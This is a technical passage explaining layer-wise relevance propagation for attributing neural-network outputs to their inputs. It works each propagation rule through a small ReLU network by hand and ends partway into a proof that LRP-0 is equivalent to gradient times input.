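# Layer-wise relevance propagation rules and their difficulties with non-linear functions

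## What layer-wise relevance propagation tries to explain

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts from that output, such as the score for "cat" on one photograph, and works backwards through the network's layers. At each layer, LRP divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it, until every pixel has a score. There are several rules for this division, and they can give different scores for the same network and photograph. A pixel that counts for "cat" under one rule may count against it under another.

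Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in a 2015 paper, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Image classifiers of that period returned a score for the whole picture but nothing that would let an expert check the decision. Bach and colleagues wanted a score for every pixel, positive for evidence in favor of the class and negative for evidence against it, with all the scores adding up to the classifier's output. The method had to work on already trained classifiers, without anyone marking the important pixels by hand. They tried it on PASCAL VOC 2009 photographs, synthetic images of geometric shapes and MNIST handwritten digits, and also on a ready-made network for the thousand categories of the ImageNet challenge.

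### Layers, activations and gradients

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a set of neurons. A neuron j receives the activations aᵢ of the neurons in the layer below (or the raw inputs, if it sits in the first layer), multiplies each by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products and adds a constant bⱼ, the bias:

zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

The sum zⱼ is neuron j's pre-activation. Each product aᵢwᵢⱼ is the amount neuron i adds to this sum, called its contribution to neuron j. Neuron j then applies a non-linear function to zⱼ and passes the result to the next layer as its activation. The most common such function in the LRP literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

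Non-linear functions make a neural network hard to explain because an input's effect depends on which neurons the other inputs have switched on. Without these functions, any stack of layers would reduce to one large weighted sum, which would be easy to explain. Networks are also too large to inspect by hand. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter by Samek, Arras and colleagues, several of whom originated LRP, reports that VGG-16, an image network from 2014, has 138 million weights and needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of 224 by 224 pixels.

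The gradient of the output is the list of its derivatives, one for each input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Networks learn using gradients, so standard software computes the whole list in one backward pass.

An attribution is a set of scores, one per input feature, that measure how much the feature contributed to one output of the model. A feature may be a pixel, a word or a measurement of air pressure. People usually display the scores as a heatmap laid over the input.

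### Linear models: sensitivity and contribution

For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, hardly anyone disputes that feature i should get the score wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its value. Samek and colleagues point out that these scores have three desirable properties. They add up to the output, apart from the bias. They depend on the input as well as the model, so a feature that is absent from the input scores zero however large its weight. Their signs separate evidence for the output from evidence against it.

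The weight alone measures something else. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital C in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an investor with one more dollar should put it in the second investment, where it earns almost ten times as much, regardless of what the investor already owns. But if x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, the predicted capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. The ranking reverses because weight times input measures contribution, or how much of the total came from each investment, while the derivative measures sensitivity, or how much another dollar in each would add.

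LRP tries to measure how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Bach and colleagues rejected plain gradient maps, which other researchers were already using to visualise classifiers, for two reasons. First, the size of the derivative at a given photograph is not directly related to the size of the output there. Second, they wanted to explain how the output differs from zero, which represents complete uncertainty in their set-up, and the gradient does not necessarily point towards an input with that output. It may lead to a nearby local maximum or minimum where the classification is unchanged.

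### Why non-linear functions have no agreed split

In the investment model, each term depends on only one input, so the total is the sum of the inputs' separate contributions. In a non-linear function, the effect of one input can depend on another. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. A network with a single ReLU can compute it, since min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The output is 1, and the problem is to determine how much of it came from each input.

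One might start from (0, 0) and change the inputs one at a time. Raising x₁ to 1 leaves the output at 0, and then raising x₂ to 3 increases it to 1, so x₂ seems to deserve all the credit. In the opposite order, x₁ gets all of it. Averaging over the two orders gives each input one half, which is its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing gains and costs.

Removing inputs does not determine the scores either. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does setting x₂ or both inputs to zero. Scores that matched all three results would need R₁ = 1, R₂ = 1 and R₁ + R₂ = 1, which is impossible. The conflict arises from requiring one number per input when the effect depends on both inputs together. Any attribution for this function has to divide the joint effect between the inputs, and the function does not determine how.

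### Three other attributions, and the reference point

Much of the evidence about LRP consists of comparisons with three simpler methods.

Gradient times input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. For a linear model, this is again weight times input. For a non-linear model, it is an approximation. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the actual input stays constant all the way to zero. In the min example, it gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

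Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, replaces the slope at one place with an average of slopes. It follows the straight line from a chosen starting input x′ to the actual input x, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has moved:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients also gives x₁ the full score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed the method, conceded that preferring this answer to the even split is "somewhat subjective".

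A leave-one-out score is the change in the output when one feature is removed. Ancona and colleagues compute it by replacing the feature with zero and running the network again. Here both inputs of the min function score 1, and the total is twice the output. The score involves no approximation, but it takes one run per feature, or 50,176 runs for a VGG-16 image if each pixel is a feature. It also depends on how much one removes at a time. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of various sizes, the main subject stood out only with the larger squares.

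The conflict over min(x₁, x₂) is one case of a general result. Ancona and colleagues proved that the scores from five methods, including the three above and one of the LRP rules, match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. They also proved that all five methods agree in that case.

All three methods also measure change relative to a reference point, or baseline, which is an input or activation. Removing a pixel, for example, means replacing it with another value, and black is only one option. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: an input of all zeros, the average of the data, a random training example, or a degraded version of the input, such as a blurred image.

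The choice of reference can change the explanation completely. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a reference of zero, the attribution explains why the prediction is 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and it spreads over the tropics and subtropics. With the average of 1850 to 1880 as the reference, it explains the warming between then and 2022, and land and the mid-latitude oceans stand out. With the predicted year 2025 as the reference, the difference to explain is only 0.3°C, and the scores are small everywhere. All three maps are correct, but each explains the difference from a different reference.

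Users of integrated gradients have to choose a reference and can report it. In gradient times input, the reference is always zero because the formula has no term for any other, and what zero means depends on how the data were prepared. If each variable has had its mean subtracted, zero represents the average input. LRP also takes no reference from the user. Its rules set one implicitly, and it varies from rule to rule.

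### Conservation and the freedom it leaves

LRP gives each neuron and input feature a score called its relevance. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the output being explained, f(x). Bach and colleagues require the relevance in every layer, down to the pixels, to sum to f(x), which is called conservation. In practice, conservation often holds only approximately because, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes, biases absorb part of the relevance, and so do the small constants that some rules add to avoid dividing by values near zero.

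Conservation resembles completeness, but it applies at every layer of the network, while completeness concerns only the inputs. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of conditions that many procedures could meet, and they showed with a linear classifier that conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible result. For example, suppose two features contribute +3 and −1 to an output of 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives 1.5 and 0.5. These scores add up to 2, but the second feature receives a positive score even though it lowered the output. Dividing in proportion to the signed contributions gives 3 and −1, which also add up to 2 and match the uncontested answer for a linear model.

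The explanation therefore depends almost entirely on the rule. The epsilon rule works with signed contributions, as in the second division. The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, and its most popular setting drops the negative ones. In a deep network, a rule is applied at every neuron, and the effects of that choice accumulate from the output down to the input.

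### Where researchers use it

Image models remain a main use of LRP, and much of this work looks for classifiers that give correct answers for the wrong reason. Researchers call these "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. An early case was a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the picture. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), LRP heatmaps show that a classifier of smiling and non-smiling faces relied on a watermark.

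Earth scientists apply LRP to networks that predict quantities instead of categories. The review by Higgs and colleagues covers networks that estimate radar reflectivity, fine-particle pollution, river flow and the drift of Arctic sea ice. In the pollution study, by Kim and colleagues (2022), a small set of inputs accounted for about 80% of the relevance, and a network retrained on those inputs alone predicted about as well. This is good evidence that the inputs were sufficient, but weaker evidence that the original network used them as the scores suggest, because weather variables are strongly correlated and one can often replace another.

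In language models the features are tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's input. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses LRP to study failures on realistic benchmarks, propagating backwards the difference between two of the model's output scores. Other researchers stop the propagation partway and score the model's internal components. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use LRP to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value from another prompt. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the same technique to look for the small groups of neurons that make the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects.

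These applications rarely come with an independent record of what each input contributed, so a plausible heatmap proves little. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations that fit their expectations, and so undervalue a method that accurately shows a network's odd behaviour. Users can't rely on agreement between methods either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For medical images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends stating which rules and parameters produced any published LRP map. Readers can use that information only if they know what each rule measures and when that quantity matches what the network computes.

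## The propagation rules, worked through on one small network

LRP needs one ordinary run of the network, followed by one pass in the opposite direction. The forward run supplies the activations that the backward pass uses to divide the relevance. The part of neuron j's relevance Rⱼ that goes to neuron i is a relevance message, written Rᵢ←ⱼ. The procedure is the same for every rule:

1. Run the network on the input and store all the activations.
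2. Pick the output neuron to explain and set its relevance to its own value. For a classifier, this is usually the class score before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities.
3. For each neuron j in the current layer, compute the messages Rᵢ←ⱼ to the neurons below it.
4. Add up the messages that reach each neuron i. The sum is its relevance Rᵢ.
5. Move down one layer and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the messages reach the input features.

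A propagation rule is a formula for the message in step 3. A tutorial from TU Berlin shows how to carry out steps 3 and 4 for a whole layer with four array operations, which compute the pre-activations zⱼ, the ratios sⱼ = Rⱼ/zⱼ, the weighted sums cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, and the relevances Rᵢ = aᵢcᵢ. Standard gradient software already computes weighted sums like cᵢ, so an explanation takes about as much computation as one gradient. According to Samek and colleagues, a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second.

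The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, two hidden neurons and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

y = 2h₂ − h₁ = 5

Both hidden neurons are active, so for this input and nearby ones the ReLUs change nothing and the network is linear: y = 2(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂. Multiplying each input by its weight attributes 2 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The second input matters more because it raises the output both by increasing h₂, which has a positive weight, and by decreasing h₁, which has a negative weight.

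### LRP-0

The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to signed contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The output has a pre-activation of 5, to which h₂ contributes 6 and h₁ contributes −1. Since the output's relevance is also 5, h₂ receives 6/5 × 5 = 6 and h₁ receives −1/5 × 5 = −1.

The pre-activation of h₁ is 1, the sum of 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The relevance of h₁ is −1, so it sends a message of 2/1 × (−1) = −2 to x₁ and one of −1/1 × (−1) = +1 to x₂. The message to x₂ is positive because x₂ reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers the output.

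The pre-activation of h₂ is 3, of which x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes 1. The relevance of h₂ is 6, so x₁ receives 4 and x₂ receives 2.

Adding up the messages gives x₁ a relevance of −2 + 4 = 2 and x₂ a relevance of 1 + 2 = 3. The total is 5, as conservation requires, and the scores match the linear formula. They also equal gradient times input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes this as a general equivalence for networks whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs.

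### ReLUs, pooling layers and biases

The ReLU does not appear in the formula. LRP passes a neuron's relevance through the non-linear function unchanged and divides it according to the contributions to the pre-activation. Bach and colleagues considered this sensible for monotonically increasing functions that map zero to zero, such as the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent. The function still has an indirect effect because it determines the neuron's activation, which affects how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above.

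An inactive ReLU neuron has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the next layer and receives no relevance. For example, changing the inputs to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 3 and y = 6. LRP-0 sends all the relevance through h₂, assigning 2 to x₁ and 4 to x₂. But setting x₂ to zero would lower the output by 5, from 6 to 1. The decrease in h₂ accounts for 4 of this drop, and the other 1 occurs because h₁ would switch on and reduce the output. The relevance of x₂ omits its effect of keeping h₁ off, because no relevance passes through h₁.

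Image networks also contain pooling layers, which summarise a small group of activations in one number. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply. Max-pooling passes on only the largest activation, and the usual treatment gives that activation all the relevance. Bach and colleagues obtained this as a limiting case by dividing relevance in proportion to each activation raised to a power p and letting p grow. For activations of 1 and 3, the larger one receives three quarters of the relevance at p = 1, nine tenths at p = 2, and all of it in the limit.

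Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the training data, is a fixed linear operation after training. Samek and colleagues merge it into the neighbouring layer of weights before applying LRP.

A bias takes a share of the relevance as if it were one more input. Bach and colleagues show that the messages to the real inputs then add up to

Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

If h₂ had a bias of +1, it would equal 4 and the output would be 7. LRP-0 would still give the inputs 2 and 3, and the remaining 2 would stay with the bias. With a bias of −1, the output would be 3, but the inputs' scores would still add up to 5 because the bias would hold −2. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be spread over the neuron's inputs. This makes the inputs' scores add up to the output, but it credits the inputs with something that does not depend on them.

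### The epsilon rule

LRP-0 divides by zⱼ, which can be close to zero when large positive and negative contributions almost cancel. If x₂ were 1.9 instead of 1, the pre-activation of h₁ would be 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, and the two inputs would receive 20 and −19 times the relevance of h₁. In this network the relevance of h₁ would be only −0.1, so the messages would be −2 and +1.9.

The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ so that it always moves the denominator away from zero:

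Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

In practice ε is small. With ε = 0.01, one of the values that Bach and colleagues used on photographs, the example gives 2.00 and 2.98. An exaggerated value of ε = 1 makes the effect easier to see:

- At the output, the denominator is 5 + 1 = 6. So h₂ receives 6/6 × 5 = 5, and h₁ receives −1/6 × 5 = −0.83.
- At h₁, the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2. So x₁ receives 2/2 × (−0.83) = −0.83, and x₂ receives −1/2 × (−0.83) = +0.42.
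- At h₂, the denominator is 3 + 1 = 4. So x₁ receives 2/4 × 5 = 2.5, and x₂ receives 1/4 × 5 = 1.25.

Both inputs end up with 1.67. The total is 3.33, so a third of the original relevance has disappeared.

Compared with LRP-0, LRP-ε multiplies the relevance each neuron passes on by |zⱼ|/(|zⱼ| + ε). Here that factor is 5/6 at the output, 3/4 at h₂ and 1/2 at h₁. The proportional loss is greatest for neurons with small pre-activations, such as h₁, which put x₂ ahead of x₁.

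The effect of ε depends on the size of the activations. If both inputs were ten times larger, ε = 1 would remove only 4% of the relevance, and x₂ would again receive more relevance than x₁ (27.9 versus 20.1). A published value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing roughly how large the network's pre-activations typically are.

Bach and colleagues compared ε = 0.01 with ε = 100 on an ImageNet classifier. The smaller constant produced more detailed heatmaps with more negative relevance. They suggested that neurons with nearly cancelling contributions send out much of the negative relevance, and that ε suppresses these neurons. Their argument was qualitative, and they had checked it on only a few images. For handwritten digits they used no constant, because with one, relevance was lost between layers, especially when they explained the score of a digit other than the one in the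 picture.

Samek and colleagues see the loss as useful because it removes weak and contradictory signals from the heatmap. But contributions that nearly cancel are not necessarily noise, since a neuron that compares two inputs, as h₁ does, has a small pre-activation whenever the inputs are similar.

### The alpha-beta rule

Bach and colleagues proposed the alpha-beta rule as another way to avoid small denominators. It divides relevance separately over the positive and the negative contributions, so neither denominator contains terms that cancel:

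Rᵢ←ⱼ = ( α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁻ ) · Rⱼ

The superscript + means that negative numbers count as zero, and the superscript − means that positive numbers count as zero. Each fraction is a share between 0 and 1. The positive contributions together receive α times the neuron's relevance Rⱼ, and the negative ones together receive −β times Rⱼ. The condition α − β = 1 makes these two amounts add up to Rⱼ.

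The sign convention for β varies between papers. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, so their α = 2 and β = −1 is the same as α = 2 and β = 1 here. Their notation also allows α = β = ½, which gives half of a neuron's relevance to the inputs that lowered its pre-activation, with the same sign as the half given to the inputs that raised it.

The simplest setting is α = 1 and β = 0, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, point out that, when activations are positive, it is identical to the z-plus rule and to the one in Excitation Backprop, a method that another group developed. In the example, it works as follows:

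- At the output, h₂ makes the only positive contribution, so it receives all 5 and h₁ receives nothing.
- At h₂, the contributions of 2 and 1 are both positive, so x₁ receives 3.33 and x₂ receives 1.67.

The scores sum to exactly 5 and none is negative, but x₁ now appears twice as important as x₂, which reverses the order LRP-0 gave. The rule drops h₁, so it misses that x₁ lowers the output by raising h₁ and that x₂ raises the output by lowering h₁.

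A negative weight affects these scores only by changing the size of the output. If the output were 2h₂ − 3h₁ = 3, the alpha-1-beta-0 scores would be 2 and 1, in the same proportion as before. The linear formula for that output is −x₁ + 5x₂, and LRP-0 gives −2 and 5. The first input would therefore lower the output, but its alpha-1-beta-0 score would still be positive.

The rule can also reverse all the signs. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) warns that alpha-beta rules assume positive activations, while the score at a network's output may be negative. If the weight of h₁ were −10, the output would be 6 − 10 = −4. h₂ would still make the only positive contribution, so it would receive the whole −4 and pass on −2.67 and −1.33. It would then appear to have lowered the score, even though it was the only neuron raising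 it.

### Alpha = 2, beta = 1, and when conservation fails

With α = 2 and β = 1, the rule keeps some negative evidence. Samek and colleagues wrote in their 2016 paper that this setting gives "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" and works well for a wide range of networks. In the example it goes wrong at h₂:

- At the output, h₂ is the only positive contribution and receives 2 × 5 = 10. The only negative one is h₁, which receives −1 × 5 = −5. The total is still 5.
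- At h₁, x₁ is the only positive contribution and receives 2 × (−5) = −10. The only negative one is x₂, which receives −1 × (−5) = +5. The total is still −5.
- At h₂, both contributions are positive. So x₁ receives 2 × 2/3 × 10 = 13.33, and x₂ receives 2 × 1/3 × 10 = 6.67. The total is 20, although h₂ had only 10 to divide.

The final scores are 3.33 for x₁ and 11.67 for x₂. They add up to 15, three times the output.

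The condition α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only at neurons that have both positive and negative contributions. If a neuron has only positive contributions, nothing receives the −β share, so the messages add up to α times the neuron's relevance, or twice its relevance when α = 2. A neuron with hundreds of inputs will nearly always have contributions of both signs. But average pooling after a ReLU has no negative contributions, because its weights and inputs are never negative, so α = 2 would double the relevance there. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule avoids this problem because its negative share is zero.

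For a neuron like h₂, the formula contains 0/0. Bach and colleagues said the rule "does not leak relevance", but their formula for neural networks has no exception for this case. They also state that β fixes the ratio of negative to positive messages at every neuron, which can only be true where both kinds exist. Elsewhere in the same paper, for an older type of image classifier, they divide the relevance equally among the inputs when the denominator is zero.

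Software must replace 0/0 with some number, and the choice changes the explanation. Adding a small constant to every denominator, as in the epsilon rule, makes the missing term zero and gives the total of 15. Dividing the missing −10 equally between the two inputs gives scores of −1.67 and 6.67. Switching to α = 1 and β = 0 at that neuron alone gives −3.33 and 8.33. Both of the last two methods restore the total of 5. The score of x₁ can therefore be positive or negative under the same named rule, depending on a detail of the code that a paper might not mention.

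Bach and colleagues include positive biases in the positive denominator and negative biases in the negative denominator, so a bias absorbs part of the relevance. The formula in the 2016 paper by Samek and colleagues sums over only the inputs, so the inputs receive all of the relevance.

### The gamma rule

The gamma rule favours positive contributions without dropping the negative ones. Samek and colleagues credit it to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ and then divides in proportion to the new contributions:

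Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

With γ = 1, positive weights double:

- At the output, the contributions become 12 from h₂ and −1 from h₁, a sum of 11. So h₂ receives 12/11 × 5 = 5.45, and h₁ receives −1/11 × 5 = −0.45.
- At h₁, they become 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, a sum of 3. So x₁ receives 4/3 × (−0.45) = −0.61, and x₂ receives −1/3 × (−0.45) = +0.15.
- At h₂, they become 4 and 2, a sum of 6. So x₁ receives 3.64 and x₂ receives 1.82.

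The scores are 3.03 for x₁ and 1.97 for x₂, which sum to 5. For an active ReLU neuron without a bias, the larger positive weights can only move the denominator further from zero, so the rule becomes more stable without losing relevance.

Setting γ = 0 gives LRP-0, and as γ grows the rule approaches alpha-1-beta-0. In the example, the input relevances move from (2, 3) towards (3.33, 1.67), and their ranking reverses at a γ of about 0.21. That value has no special significance in the network, so which input ranks as more important depends on the user's choice of γ.

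Like the alpha-beta rule, the gamma rule is unsuitable for a negative output. In the variant with a weight of −10 and an output of −4, the adjusted contributions at the output are 12 and −10, which sum to +2. The neuron h₂ would receive a relevance of 12/2 × (−4) = −24, even though it raises the score.

### Rules for the input layer

Unlike ReLU activations, a network's inputs can be negative. Image software often subtracts an average from each pixel, which makes dark pixels negative. The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume positive inputs, so the TU Berlin tutorial stops its main loop one layer above the pixels and uses a special rule for the last step. Three such rules are common.

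The w-squared rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, wᵢⱼ² / Σₖwₖⱼ². It suits inputs that can take any value, and it does not use the input's value.

The box rule is for inputs with a known range, such as pixels. If input i lies between lᵢ and hᵢ, the rule replaces the contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ with

xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

For a positive weight this equals (xᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢⱼ, and for a negative weight it equals (xᵢ − hᵢ)wᵢⱼ. Neither is ever negative, because each is the pixel's contribution to the neuron's input minus the smallest contribution the pixel could make within its range.

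The flat rule gives every input of a neuron an equal share of that neuron's relevance. Samek and colleagues recommend it for showing which region of an image a neuron responds to, without distinguishing features inside the region.

Suppose LRP-0 has given the hidden neurons relevances of −1 and 6. All the weights in the first layer are 1 or −1, so the w-squared and flat rules both give each input 2.5. If the inputs can range from 0 to 3, the box rule gives 3.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂. All three rules preserve the total of 5, but none produces the 2 and 3 that the linear formula gives.

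### Composite strategies

Bach and colleagues applied one rule to a whole neural network. Later work usually applies different rules at different depths, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues call a composite strategy. In the version they describe, the fully connected layers near the output use LRP-0 or the epsilon rule with a small ε. The convolutional layers below, where each neuron responds to a small patch of the image, use the alpha-beta rule with α set to 1 or 2. The input layer uses the flat or box rule.

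The main reason for this design is gradient shattering. In a deep ReLU network, a small change to the input can switch many neurons on or off, so the gradient varies abruptly between almost identical images. A heatmap based on the gradient at one image looks like noise. LRP-0 has the same problem because it follows the gradient, and so does the epsilon rule when ε is small.

Using alpha-beta in every layer removes the noise but makes the heatmaps for different classes look alike. Kohlbrenner and colleagues showed both effects by giving VGG-16 a photograph of a cat and a dog. The heatmaps were intricate and hard to read when LRP-0 was used throughout. Alpha-beta produced clean maps, but the one for "tiger cat" highlighted much the same areas as the one for "Bernese mountain dog". The composite maps were readable and separated the animals. In tests on two large collections of photographs, composites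 also placed more of their positive relevance on the labelled object.

The position of each rule matters because the layers near the output distinguish the classes. Two classes may rely on many of the same lower-level features and differ mainly in which of them count against the class. If alpha-1-beta-0 discards the negative contributions at the top, no rule lower down can bring them back. In the example, using LRP-0 at the output and alpha-1-beta-0 below it works like this:

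- At the output, h₂ receives 6 and h₁ receives −1, as before.
- At h₁, only x₁ contributes positively, so it receives the whole −1.
- At h₂, x₁ receives 4 and x₂ receives 2.

The composite gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 2. It accounts for h₁'s negative effect on the output and lowers x₁'s score for raising h₁. But it still doesn't raise x₂'s score for lowering h₁, so x₁ still scores higher.

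Kohlbrenner and colleagues also varied how many of the lower layers used the flat rule. The map showed details such as the pattern of the fur when only the three lowest convolutional layers used it, but only the general area of the animal when all the convolutional layers did. A user can therefore change the apparent scale of the evidence without changing the network.

Samek and colleagues give another reason for favouring positive contributions in convolutional layers. They argue that when many such layers are stacked, it is hard to tell whether a single pixel had a positive or a negative effect, and more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels. This is a reasonable argument for a readable heatmap, but a weaker one for an accurate account of the function. If the network's output really does change abruptly from one image to the next, a noisy map may correctly describe its local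 behaviour. In the small example, the composite departs from the linear formula even though the formula contains no noise.

Practice is not settled either. For a new ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with alpha-1-beta-0 in every hidden layer, partly because it has no parameter to set. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that using the rule uniformly, which is close to this suggestion, separates classes poorly. Samek and colleagues also report that the rule is not selective enough on typical image classifiers, although it did better than a composite on a network that answers questions about pictures. The epsilon rule worked well for a text classifier.

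### What the user has to choose

Software makes the standard combinations of rules easy to apply. Koenen and Wright list iNNvestigate for the Keras library, and Captum and Zennit for PyTorch. Their own package, innsight, implements the method in R. Zennit's documentation demonstrates a ready-made composite, EpsilonPlusFlat, named after the rules it combines. A preset still fixes a rule for each type of layer and the values of any constants, and each of these choices leaves something out.

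| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | The effect of inputs that keep a neuron switched off |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | Also relevance at every neuron, most of all where contributions nearly cancel |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.03 | 1.97 | 5 | Part of the weight of negative contributions |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 | All negative contributions |
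| Alpha = 2, beta = 1 | 3.33 | 11.67 | 15 | The actual balance of positive and negative contributions, which it replaces with a fixed ratio |
| LRP-0 at the output, alpha-1-beta-0 below | 3 | 2 | 5 | Negative contributions below the output layer |

If a task has an objective measure of quality, Samek and colleagues recommend trying several combinations of rules and keeping the one that scores best. The result then depends on the measure. For instance, choosing rules by how much relevance falls on the labelled object would favour maps that hide a network's reliance on the background.

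Comparing the sum of the scores with the output is an easy check on any LRP map. In this example, it would reveal the third of the relevance that ε = 1 removed and the surplus of 10 under α = 2. Gamma, alpha-1-beta-0 and the composite would pass, even though each put the wrong input first, because their scores add up to exactly 5, the network's output.

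## Proofs that link the epsilon rule to gradient times input

In the worked network, LRP-0 gave the inputs the same scores as gradient times input. In 2016 two groups proved that the scores are always identical in networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. This may seem surprising, since Bach and colleagues had presented LRP as different from methods based on derivatives, partly because its formulas do not require a network's functions to be differentiable. Shrikumar and colleagues followed the relevance through two successive layers and showed that the activation in between cancels. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues proved the result by induction from the output down in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016).

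### The proof, layer by layer

Let y be the output being explained and f the non-linear function that each neuron applies to its pre-activation. The claim is that the relevance of every neuron equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ

This is true at the output neuron, where the relevance is y and the derivative of y with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for all neurons j in some layer. LRP-0 then gives a neuron i in the layer below

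Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ / zⱼ) · ∂y/∂aⱼ

The chain rule for derivatives gives almost the same sum:

∂y/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · f′(zⱼ) · ∂y/∂aⱼ

The only difference is that LRP-0 has aⱼ/zⱼ where the chain rule has the slope f′(zⱼ). For a ReLU these are equal. Both are 1 when the unit is active, because it returns its pre-activation unchanged, and both are 0 when it is inactive, because it returns zero. The claim therefore also holds for the layer below, and repeating the argument extends it to the inputs.

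The same argument applies to max-pooling, because its derivative is 1 for the largest activation and 0 for the others, which matches how LRP divides relevance there.

In the worked network, dividing each relevance by the corresponding activation should therefore recover the derivatives. For the hidden neurons this gives −1/1 = −1 and 6/3 = 2, which are their weights in y = 2h₂ − h₁. For the inputs it gives 2/2 = 1 and 3/1 = 3, the coefficients in y = x₁ + 3x₂.

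The proof also shows that small pre-activations are less of a problem than they seem. A message would grow without bound as zⱼ approaches zero if Rⱼ stayed fixed, but in a ReLU network Rⱼ contains the factor aⱼ, which shrinks with zⱼ and cancels it. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out that computing gradient times input gives the LRP-0 scores without division.

### Conditions for the equivalence

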